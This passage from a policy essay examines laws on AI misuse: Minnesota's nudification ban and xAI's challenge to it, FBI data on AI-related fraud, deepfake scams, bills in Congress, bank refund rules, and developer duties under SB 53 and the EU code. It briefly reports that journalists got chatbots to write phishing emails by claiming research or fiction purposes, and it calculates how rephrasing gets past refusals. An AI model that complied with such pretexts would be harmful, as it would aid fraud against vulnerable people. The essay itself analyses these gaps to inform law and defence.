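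xAI's objections to the law's breadth have some basis. The law takes its definition of an intimate part from Minnesota's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast. xAI says the ban could therefore cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear, as well as political satire. The ban has no exception for consent, or for medical, artistic or journalistic work.

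The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied that satire is exempt because the ban covers only images that a reasonable person would believe, and that a consenting adult can take a nude photograph instead. But it accepted that the law covers an AI image that puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo. On that reading, a shop might break the law if, at a customer's request, its software turned a photograph of her in a coat into one of her in a bikini. The state has a stronger argument in that xAI gave no figures for how many lawful images the ban would affect. To have the whole law struck down, xAI would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, which cover a great many images of child sexual abuse.

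The two sides also disagree about whether the ban regulates speech. The state says it is regulating conduct, and compares Grok Imagine's nudification feature to a lock pick, a device whose sale expresses no idea. xAI calls the law a ban on tools of visual expression. If the courts agree with the state, the law needs only to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If they agree with xAI, the law faces strict scrutiny.

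xAI also complains about the penalties. By its arithmetic, a business whose users generated 100,000 forbidden images would owe $50 billion, as TechSpot reports. The $500,000 is a maximum, so a court could order far less, but even one penalty of that size could ruin a startup.

The US Justice Department shares some of these concerns. On August 18 it filed a statement arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

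The early rulings had little to do with these arguments. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of July 31, Judge Donovan Frank refused to stop the law from taking effect the next day because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. He cited an earlier ruling that criticized a similar delay in a challenge to the state's election deepfake law.

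On September 4 Frank refused a longer injunction. He found that the delay suggested xAI did not really fear irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). xAI appealed the same day, and on September 9 Frank declined to suspend the law during the appeal.

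The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law on October 2, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The law had been in force for two months. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relays a report by CBS Minnesota. Courts normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they grant such an injunction, so the judges may have doubts about the law, but the order is weak evidence of what those doubts are.

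Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable. xAI says that strict liability discourages even companies that forbid nudification and enforce their rules. The state answers that xAI can count the unlawful images on its own service and has still failed to stop them. That is a good argument that xAI would lose under a knowledge test like the one in the Rytr order, but a weaker one for having no such test, because the next defendant might be a careful company whose safeguards failed once. A legislature could keep strict liability for apps built for nudification and let the makers of general image tools defend themselves by showing that they took reasonable precautions.

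### Why a similar ban would not suit reviews

Minnesota's approach suits nudification because the function has almost no lawful use that people would miss. Some adults may want a realistic nude image of themselves, but they have other ways to get one. The state says the vast majority of these images are made without consent, and its case is strongest for images of actual nudity. The swimwear examples are a problem with the definition, which the legislature could narrow while keeping the ban.

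A company can also screen for the banned images. Software can often recognise a request to undress someone in a photograph, and can check the finished image before showing it to the user. These checks make mistakes, but the company knows what to look for.

Reviews are different, because whether a review is honest depends on facts outside the text. "The room was spotless and the staff remembered my name" is honest only if it happened, and Rytr's software would have produced the same sentence either way. If a legislature forbade companies to let users generate reviews, honest customers would lose a useful tool. If it forbade only false reviews but imposed $500,000 penalties regardless of what the company knew, most companies would presumably remove the feature, because they could not check whether each customer had stayed at the hotel.

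A fake review also does its harm later than a nudified image. It misleads nobody until it is published, whereas a nudified image can humiliate its subject even if only one person sees it. This leaves more time to act against a fake review, and the website that publishes it can sometimes check whether the reviewer bought the product.

A legislature that wanted to use Minnesota's method against fake reviews would need to ban a narrower function, such as automatically posting reviews under invented identities. Hardly any honest customer needs that function, and a company selling it would know what it was for. The function would probably also be inherently deceptive under the Rytr order, so the FTC could act without a new statute, though a statute could add penalties for a first offence.

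## Scams run with AI by people the law cannot reach

Many of the people who run scams with AI live abroad and use false names, so a law can forbid what they do without affecting them. By contrast, the FTC knew where to find Rytr, and xAI went to court voluntarily.

The best official figures for the United States are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025 the center received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2.2%) mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

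The average loss in a complaint that mentioned AI was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. The difference may not all be due to AI, because investment fraud, in which victims tend to lose a lot however the scammer works, made up 71% of the AI-related losses but only 41% of all losses.

### Why the shares may be too low

The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it refers to AI. Victims can only mention what they noticed, and the FBI says many do not realise how far AI may be involved.

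Business email compromise is a good example. In this fraud, someone poses as an executive or a supplier and gets an employee to wire money. A chatbot can write a convincing email of this kind in seconds, but only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it mentioned AI, or one in about 180. It is hard to believe that so few of these swindlers were using chatbots by 2025. (The FBI's breakdown by type of crime leaves out roughly two fifths of the AI-related complaints, so the true number is probably somewhat higher, but not by enough to change the point.)

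The label can also overstate AI's role. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading bot" might mention AI even if the scammer never used any, and a scammer who did use AI might have got the money without it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", which is probably right for losses to scams that involved AI. But the figure doesn't measure how much AI added to fraud, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of that.

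Many victims never complain to the FBI. In written testimony to a Senate committee in July, Winters (2026) cited an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, that Americans lost nearly $150 billion to scams in 2025, including unreported losses. This is about seven times the FBI's total. If AI's share of the unreported losses was also 4.3%, AI-related scams cost around $6.4 billion. Under-reporting makes the FBI's dollar figures too low, but it affects the percentages only if victims of AI scams are more or less likely than others to complain.

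Even if the true share is several times higher, much of the fraud against Americans doesn't depend on AI. A law that covered only AI-assisted scams wouldn't help victims of other fraud.

### The fake meeting at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were all deepfakes. The employee had been suspicious at first, but he sent the fraudsters HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers, according to Fortune (2024).

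The technology was less advanced than it sounds. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024 that doesn't name the firm, the police believed the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips of the executive. There was no real interaction on the call, so an unexpected question might have exposed the fraudsters. They ended the call on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

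The money went to five local bank accounts. The police had arrested no one when Dezeen covered the case in May 2024, and they were still investigating in late June. They do not seem to have announced any arrest or recovery since.

Hong Kong had a law against this. In the same answer, the government called deception "a serious offence" and said that most of its laws against crime in the real world also apply online. The police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases by the end of May 2024. They had solved one, arresting nine members of a local gang suspected of using face-swapping software to borrow HK$200,000 in other people's names. The two unsolved cases, Arup's and another fake video call with a chief financial officer, involved almost HK$204 million, about a thousand times as much.

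Three cases are far too few to establish a pattern. But unsurprisingly, the police caught a gang operating locally and had more trouble with strangers who appeared only on a screen.

### When the police do find them

Prosecutors can sometimes reach foreign scammers. On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men they accuse of stealing more than $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), a fake chief executive would ask an employee for help with a confidential deal and refer the employee to a law firm, where the fraudsters also posed as the lawyers. The alleged victims include a Missouri hospital system that lost $4.8 million and a British financial technology company that lost $11.6 million.

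Police arrested two of the men in Spain and one in the United Kingdom. Bot Mutiny's *AI CEO Impersonation Fraud* (2026) reports that the charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and conspiracy. None of these charges depends on a law about AI. The men are presumed innocent, and the United States is still waiting for their extradition.

This case is the best recent evidence for a16z's view that governments should punish harmful use under existing law. But it took losses of a size few victims ever suffer, and help from police in two other countries. The scheme had allegedly been running for well over a year before the first arrest, in June 2026. Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026; the headline is in Australian dollars) reports that, according to the indictment, the men sent the money through accounts in the United States, Spain, Greece,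 Singapore, China and elsewhere and then turned it into cryptocurrency. The hospitals may get little of it back even if prosecutors win.

A retired teacher who lost $3,000 can't expect that kind of effort. In 2025 the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about the two types of fraud it associates with illegal call centres, with losses of over $2.9 billion. That year it helped police in India, where many of these call centres operate, to make about 175 arrests. That is roughly one arrest for every 460 complaints, which gives some idea of how far enforcement lags behind. The ratio doesn't measure a given swindler's chance of being caught, because some call centres are outside India and a single one can cheat hundreds of people. In December 2025, for instance, Indian police arrested six people accused of cheating more than 600 Americans.

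### Why longer sentences barely matter

The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a criminal weighs his expected gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Real criminals are not this calculating, but the model helps show what a change in the law could achieve.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a swindler abroad takes $250,000 a year from American victims and spends $50,000 on software, phone lines and people to move the money. For each year's work, he has a one in 200 chance of being caught and convicted, and the sentence would be 20 years. If he considers each year in prison as bad as losing $100,000, the full sentence is as bad as losing $2 million. With a one in 200 chance of conviction, his expected loss is only $10,000.

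| What changes | Takings | Expenses | Expected cost of prison | What the fraud is worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $250,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| **The sentence rises to 30 years** | $250,000 | $50,000 | $15,000 | $185,000 |
| **The chance of conviction rises to one in 20** | $250,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Banks or carriers stop half of his takings** | $125,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $65,000 |

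Adding ten years to the prison sentence reduces the fraud's value to the scammer by less than 3%. The sentence would have to be 400 years long to deter him by itself.

In this model, doubling the prison sentence deters a swindler exactly as much as doubling the chance of conviction. But a sentence can't rise much above 20 years before it exceeds the criminal's remaining life, whereas the police could become ten times as likely to catch him and still catch only one swindler in 20. The model also overstates how well long sentences deter, because people care less about the distant future. If the swindler gives each year in prison 10% less weight than the year before, extending the sentence from 20 years to 30 makes it only about 9% worse to him.

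Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. A 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that the likelihood of being caught deters people than that lengthening already long sentences does.

Long prison sentences still have some uses. Scammers in prison can't call more victims, and the threat of 20 years may persuade an accomplice to testify. Many scams also need people inside the United States to open bank accounts or collect cash, and these people are much more likely to be arrested than the callers. Their expected punishment may already be substantial, and a longer sentence would increase it more than it would for the callers.

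The approach in the last row of the table does not require anyone to find the swindler. If banks or carriers stopped more than 76% of his takings, he would be better off giving up, even if his chance of going to prison stayed the same.

### Two bills that would punish AI fraud more severely

Two bills in Congress would add AI provisions to criminal fraud law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced one of them, the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, on November 25, 2025. It would raise the maximum fines for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering to between $1 million and $2 million, and set maximum prison terms of 20 to 30 years when the criminal used AI (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *New legislation targets scammers that use AI to deceive*, 2025). The bill would also make impersonating federal officials with AI a crime (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize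 deepfakes of federal officials*, 2025).

Federal law already allows up to 20 years for wire fraud and 30 for bank fraud, so the new prison terms may add very little. The three men accused of the $129 million fraud each face five counts with a maximum of 20 years and two with a maximum of two years. Served consecutively, those maximums would total 104 years each. Actual sentences are usually much shorter, so the statutory maximum is not what limits them.

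Higher fines would not change much either. Federal courts can already fine an offender up to twice what the victims lost. In a $129 million fraud, that is up to $258 million, far more than the bill's $2 million. A small swindler who has spent the money or hidden it abroad will probably not pay either amount.

The AI Fraud Accountability Act would create a new offence of using a highly realistic digital impersonation of a real or imaginary person with intent to defraud, according to *Senators Blunt Rochester and Sheehy Introduce AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's office. She and Senator Tim Sheehy introduced the bill on March 4, 2026, and Representative Vern Buchanan is sponsoring it in the House.

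It is hard to think of a scam that this offence would cover and wire fraud would not. If someone phones a teacher in a cloned voice to get her savings, a prosecutor can charge wire fraud even if she hangs up before paying. Because the new offence also requires intent, it would not help with an AI agent that invents a lie nobody ordered. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the voice was a digital imitation and not a human mimic, usually without a recording from the victim.

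Rep. Vern Buchanan's office promotes the bill by promising that "if you use AI to defraud Americans, you will be prosecuted." Certain prosecution would be a very effective deterrent, but the bill cannot ensure it for scammers whom the police can't identify or whose governments won't extradite them. A new offence might still be useful if it led the Justice Department to count AI frauds properly or give them more attention, though the department could do both under existing law.

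Neither bill seems to have left committee. PolicySoup's tracking page for the first, *AI Fraud Deterrence Act*, showed it with the House Judiciary Committee as of June 2026. The Senate version of the second bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 3982* (2026), went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The House version, U.S. Congress' *AI Fraud Accountability Act* (2026), went to four committees. The law firm Steptoe (2026) still listed it in a tracker of federal AI legislation updated on August 3.

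### What developers can refuse

When a swindler is out of the law's reach, others may still be able to stop the fraud, starting with the developer of the AI model. The developer can train the model to refuse requests for help with fraud and can close the accounts of people who keep asking. Dean Ball's worry about thousands of frauds in a day is largely an argument for making developers take these steps.

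In tests that the leading developers published in 2025 and 2026, their models generally refused the great majority of plainly harmful requests, but competent scammers avoid making such requests. An email asking pensioners to donate to a children's charity looks the same whether or not the charity exists. Rytr would have had the same difficulty with hotel reviews. In 2025 Reuters journalists and a Harvard researcher got several well-known chatbots to write phishing emails aimed at older people. Some refused at first but complied when the journalists said the emails were for research or a novel. About 11% of the 108 older volunteers who received a selection of the emails clicked on a link.

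Even a high refusal rate does little to stop a scammer on its own. If a model refuses 95% of his requests and he can keep rephrasing them, he will succeed after about 20 attempts on average, which might take ten minutes. If the developer closes his account after five refusals, he has only a 23% chance of succeeding before he needs a new one. Refusals therefore work far better when the developer also watches for repeated attempts and makes new accounts inconvenient to open.

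OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports about accounts they closed for misuse. Scammers in these reports used chatbots for fairly routine tasks, such as translating messages, writing fake job advertisements and composing replies to lonely people on dating apps. The reports show that developers can catch some scammers, but not what proportion, because developers don't know about the ones they miss. Developers also rarely see the victim or the payment.

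Being too strict also does harm, because a model that refused to discuss scams couldn't help people recognize them. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to check whether something was a scam up to three times as often as scammers used it to run one. The company has an interest in saying so, but the estimate is plausible.

Voice-cloning companies have an easier task, because they can ask for proof that the speaker agreed, such as a recording of the speaker reading a randomly chosen sentence. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful safeguard of this kind. Such a safeguard is cheap to add and a strong candidate for a rule that binds toolmakers.

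All these measures stop working once a scammer switches to a downloadable model that nobody monitors. The most capable models usually can't be downloaded, but a scammer doesn't need one to write a love letter or imitate a voice for 30 seconds. Safeguards at the big developers therefore mainly stop careless and unskilled scammers. They are still worth having, because cheap AI draws many such people into fraud, but a well-organised gang will get around them.

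### Making banks refund victims

A scammer who uses a fake voice still has to collect the money, which often involves a bank. Duties on banks are general law, because they also apply to scams that don't use AI. They fall on a company that the government can easily find and that can afford to pay, rather than on the scammer.

Banks can stop a good deal of money without anyone arresting the thief, if they hear about a fraud quickly. In 2025 the FBI asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million, or 58%. In one case, the FBI had a bank freeze an account over a fraudulent house purchase in Missouri. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the problem, so the city's bank was able to recall the payment. But victims reported these cases early, and $679 million is about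 3% of all the losses reported to IC3 that year.

American banks have limited reason to do more about these scams. Regulation E mainly protects customers against payments they did not authorise. If a scammer uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to send the money herself, she has authorised the payment and usually bears the loss.

Since October 7, 2024, banks and other payment firms in the United Kingdom have had to refund customers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent. The deduction and the negligence exception don't apply to customers whose vulnerability left them less able to protect themselves.

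It was clever to make the receiving firm pay half. Scammers need accounts to receive the money, and often use ones rented from other people. The bank that opened those accounts can do much more about them than the victim's bank can, but until 2024 it had little financial reason to act.

The scheme has helped victims. The Payment Systems Regulator, which created it, reported that firms returned nearly 90% of the money covered by the scheme in its first nine months. Under the voluntary arrangements of 2023, victims got back about two thirds, and the share depended heavily on which bank they used.

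It is less clear that the scheme has reduced fraud. According to UK Finance, the banks' trade association, the number of these scams fell by about 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but the amount stolen rose by about 12%, largely because of investment scams. Critics had predicted that customers would become careless if they knew the bank would reimburse them. The fall in cases is some evidence against this, though half a year of data can't settle it. Honest customers also face delayed payments and whatever costs the banks pass on in charges.

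The rule would not have helped Arup, because it protects only consumers, very small businesses and small charities, and covers only payments within the United Kingdom. If the retired teacher had been British and had paid by bank transfer to a British account, she would have got back everything except perhaps £100, without having to prove that the presenter's voice was a clone.

A bigger gap is that the British rule does not cover cryptocurrency payments, or bank transfers that victims make to accounts they control, such as one at a cryptocurrency exchange. In the FBI's figures, complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency account for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, or 74%. A refund rule copied from the British one might therefore fail to cover most of the money that Americans report losing to AI-related scams.

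### Making phone carriers and platforms block scams

Scammers usually reach their victims through a phone company or an online platform. American regulators can already act against a careless carrier, as the Federal Communications Commission did over a robocall that imitated President Biden. Australia has gone further by imposing one set of duties on several industries.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework took effect on July 1, 2026 for banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms, according to *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention* (Gupta, 2026). These companies must take steps to prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams, and the most serious failures can lead to fines of more than A$50 million. Victims can complain to an outside dispute body, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, according to *Scams Prevention Framework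 applications open for AFCA membership* (Libatique, 2026).

This covers parts of a scam that the British refund rule does not. Suppose a scammer advertises a fake investment on a social media platform with a deepfake of a television presenter, follows up by phone and gets the victim to make a bank transfer. The platform is best placed to check who bought the advertisement. The carrier can see that one customer is making thousands of short calls from a number that isn't theirs, and the bank can see a pensioner sending her savings to an account that opened last week. None of them has to decide whether AI made the video. If one of them recognises the scam and is required to tell the others, they have a better chance of stopping it.

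Australia's approach is weaker than Britain's on compensation. A British victim can usually get a refund without showing that her bank was at fault, whereas an Australian victim generally has to establish that a company failed in its duties, and when three companies are involved, each can blame the other two. *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* (Libatique, 2026) reports that a September agreement on complaints between the financial complaints body and the telecommunications ombudsman might change how companies share these losses. *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement*, an opinion article in Independent Australia, criticises Australia for still leaving many victims to bear the cost while other countries refund them. The criticism seems fair where victims are concerned, but refunds paid by banks alone give platforms no reason to refuse scammers' advertising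 money.

The framework has been in force for only five months, so it is too early to say whether it works. Even when figures are available, they will be hard to interpret, because the losses that Australians reported had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, to A$2 billion, after the government set up a National Anti-Scam Centre to help companies and police share information. The new duties might prolong that fall, or the easiest reductions may already have been made.

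Americans who want platforms to do more are mostly relying on lawsuits. Winters told the Senate committee that the Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta, the owner of Facebook, alleging that it knowingly allowed scam advertisements and misled users about its safeguards. Another bill in Steptoe's tracker would require platforms to have procedures for verifying advertisers' identities, detecting fraudulent advertisements and letting users report them. It has attracted less attention than the proposed 30-year prison sentences for AI fraud, but it would probably prevent more scams, because the companies it covers have offices in California and are within reach of US law.

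## Do safety duties on AI developers reach fraud and manipulation?

Banks, phone carriers and platforms can stop some scams, and British and Australian law now gives them reasons to try. The largest AI developers also have legal duties in California and the European Union, and six AI companies accepted further commitments at the White House in September 2026. These rules were written mainly with disasters in mind, such as a biological attack or a model that escapes its developer's control. But a model capable enough to raise those worries can also persuade someone to hand over their savings.

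Suppose scammers using the same advanced model phone people over six months and persuade 20,000 of them to pay $3,000 each for a worthless course, as the retired teacher did. The total loss is $60 million. Suppose also that the developer is large enough to fall under all three sets of duties.

### California's billion-dollar threshold

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, so the law regulates partly by company as well as by model. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

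Nearly everything depends on what counts as a catastrophic risk. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must be likely to play a substantial part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in property losses above $1 billion. All of that harm must come from "a single incident". The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
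- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item nearly names fraud, because it includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by knowingly lying to them. The wording also deals with an AI's lack of a guilty mind, because the test is what crime the conduct would be if a human had done it. Paul Ohm made a similar comparison for the senators.

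The table applies these tests to the $60 million, first with many unconnected scammers directing the model themselves, and then with one gang that launches an AI agent and leaves it to work alone.

| Test in SB 53 | Many scammers directing the model | One unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| **More than 50 people dead or seriously injured** | No | No |
| **More than $1 billion lost** | No | No |
| **A single incident** | Probably not | Arguably |
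| **No meaningful human oversight** | No | Yes |
| **Theft by false pretense, if a human did it** | Yes | Yes |

The $1 billion threshold is the clearest obstacle. Sixty million dollars is 6% of that, and a fraud that took $3,000 from each victim would need more than 333,000 victims to reach it. The $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025 would fall short even if a single gang had caused all of them.

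Under the oversight test, a gang that directs the model call by call is outside the definition, even if it steals $2 billion. The definition might cover the gang if it let an agent find the victims and collect the money. This makes sense in a law about autonomous systems, but it leaves out most of the scams that people report today.

California's SB 53 does not define "single incident". A court would probably not treat frauds by unconnected scammers as one incident just because they used the same model. It is less clear how a court would treat a campaign by a single gang. A similar dispute arose after the September 11 attacks, when the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers disagreed over whether two planes hitting two towers made one loss or two. Courts found one loss where the policy grouped losses from "one series of similar causes", but a jury found two under policies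 with no such definition. If judges took the same approach to SB 53, the lack of a definition would help developers.

SB 53 could still matter before losses reach $1 billion, because a risk can be catastrophic before the harm occurs. A developer that learned of one unsupervised agent taking $60 million ought to ask whether others could take more than $1 billion. But the developer sets its own thresholds for that assessment. If it breaks the law, the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for that penalty, and the statute gives the 20,000 victims no share of it.

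The law does even less about misinformation. If the stranger's fabricated clip led more than 50 people to refuse a vaccine and die, that still would not meet the definition, because making a false video is not among the listed kinds of conduct.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU code

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The definition sets no minimum number of casualties or amount of financial loss. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group.

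A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a code of practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would need it. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind developers that don't sign. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

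Every signatory to the code must assess four risks. Three are the usual ones: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large cyberattacks. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The target must be either a large population or someone who makes high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, with particular emphasis on long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The description does not mention fraud, but it fits a scam call in a cloned voice fairly well. It applies whether or not a human is directing the model.

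The code gives no figure for a large population. The count should probably include everyone the scammers tried to deceive, since the definition concerns targeting. If one call in 200 succeeded, they targeted 4 million people, roughly the population of Croatia. An employee who can wire $25 million, like the one at Arup, might count as a high-stakes decision-maker.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must do the following:

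1. It writes scenarios showing how the harm might come about.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It sets measurable tiers, based on the model's capabilities, and uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it holds the model back or adds safeguards, such as filters, refusals or access for vetted users only, and then assesses the risk again.
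5. After release, it monitors what the model does and how people use it.

For example, a developer might find that in a simulated sale, its model gets volunteers to hand over money twice as often as a professional caller does. If the developer's own risk tiers class that result as unacceptable, it cannot release the model until its safeguards have reduced the risk. This restriction applies before anyone loses money and does not depend on any fraud reaching a threshold.

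This approach is weak because the developer writes the scenarios and sets the tiers. It could test only for election propaganda and never check whether the model can sell a worthless course. If the AI Office objected, the developer could reply that ordinary scams are not specific to the most advanced models, since a much weaker downloadable model can write a convincing phishing email. That argument is good for emails but less convincing for an agent that can hold thousands of fluent, personalised conversations at once.

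European Partnership for Democracy (2025) welcomed the code's references to manipulation and democratic processes but found them too vague, particularly on elections. The code still goes further on misinformation than SB 53. Signatories must also consider risks from "false content" when they look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists. An obvious scenario to assess would be a network of 10,000 fake accounts arguing about an election, not a single clip edited by a stranger.

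The 20,000 frauds might also require an incident report. Under the code, a developer must tell the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model's involvement led to "serious harm to property". It must look for such incidents in police and media reports. But a developer could argue that lost savings are not harm to property, since the EU's new Product Liability Directive treats purely financial loss separately from property damage. It could also argue that a $3,000 loss is not serious enough. Samwald and colleagues allow a developer to put several similar incidents into one report. This suggests that each fraud is a separate incident and must be serious by itself, in which case 20,000 moderate losses might never require a report.

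### What six companies agreed to at the White House

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

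Mascellino's list of risks includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, along with models that hack into systems in unintended ways, but not fraud or misinformation. A company that took the promise about alignment seriously would presumably look for agents that start to defraud people unprompted. That promise is harder to apply to the scam with 20,000 victims, because the model did what the scammers told it to do.

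The accord sets no thresholds, so it makes no difference whether the frauds count as one incident. It also carries no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters that it was morally binding. If the developer did nothing about the scams, the victims would have no claim under the accord. The accord's content could still improve, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the White House said on December 3 that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Adding fraud to those standards would cost the companies little.

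### When a developer breaks its own promise

Developers make many public statements about safety, some required by statute and others meant to reassure customers. General law can hold them to these statements even when the harm is far too small for a safety statute to cover.

Suppose the developer's website says, "We suspend any account reported for fraud within 24 hours," but nobody read the reports for months and the scammers kept their accounts. The FTC could charge deception under Section 5 because the promise is specific and checkable. It would not have to show a loss of $1 billion, a single incident or an unsupervised agent. In 2020 the FTC brought a similar case against Zoom, alleging that the company had promised end-to-end encryption for video calls and supplied something weaker. The charge did not depend on a law requiring end-to-end encryption.

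This approach has limits. "We take fraud seriously" is too vague to check, and a company that nearly always meets its 24-hour deadline has not deceived people just because it missed one scammer. The developer could also try to show that its subscribers do not choose a chatbot based on how it treats swindlers. The 20,000 victims probably never saw the promise. A first case under Section 5 also usually brings no fine.

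A more basic problem is that a developer can avoid liability by promising less. SB 53 partly solves this for catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish a framework and making them liable if they do not follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers have no comparable duty to say how they handle fraud. If a legislature required them to publish how quickly they act on reports of scams, the FTC and state attorneys general would have a specific statement to enforce. SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so California could still use its ordinary consumer law against a developer that lied about fraud.

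The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a rule that fits even better. A trader can mislead consumers by telling them it follows a code of conduct and then breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in that code, if the breach is likely to affect what the average consumer decides to buy. A developer that advertised that it followed the AI code and then skipped the tests for manipulation might be liable, though it is not settled that the AI code counts as a code of conduct under the directive.

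The same reasoning could give the White House Accord some legal force. A company that falsely told customers an outside auditor had approved its controls would be making an ordinary false claim about a product. The FTC might be reluctant to sue, since Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, but state attorneys general are independent of him and could still sue.

### Should laws about catastrophes cover everyday fraud?

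The argument against extending these rules to fraud and manipulation is strong. In SB 53's findings, California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as their concerns, and said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The State Assembly's analysis of the bill sets out the same high thresholds. The FBI received about 61 AI-related complaints a day in 2025. If each had been a reportable incident, California's emergency office might have had to read hundreds of reports of romance scams to find one about a pathogen. Developers would have the same problem with their small safety teams, which have harder things to test.

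This is a convincing argument against amending SB 53 to cover the 20,000 frauds. Legislators would have to lower the dollar threshold by more than 94%, count unrelated frauds together and drop the human oversight test. That would create a general duty to prevent crime, but it would bind only companies whose models most scammers don't need, and a voice-cloning company with 20 employees would still be exempt.

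The argument is much weaker against applying what the laws already say. California's legislators included theft by false pretense, so a large developer that tests for biological weapons but ignores the possibility of huge, autonomous frauds has left a gap in its framework. In the EU, harmful manipulation is on the same mandatory list as weapons. Without a new law, the AI Office could issue guidance saying that developers should include large-scale scams among their scenarios.

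## Fake recordings of politicians: the Biden robocall and the state laws on election deepfakes

The best-known American example of a fabricated recording of a politician is a January 2024 robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting. Regulators, prosecutors and voters all took legal action against the man behind it under laws that are not specific to AI. Many states have since passed election deepfake laws, and federal judges have ruled against several of those laws.

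### Nine thousand calls

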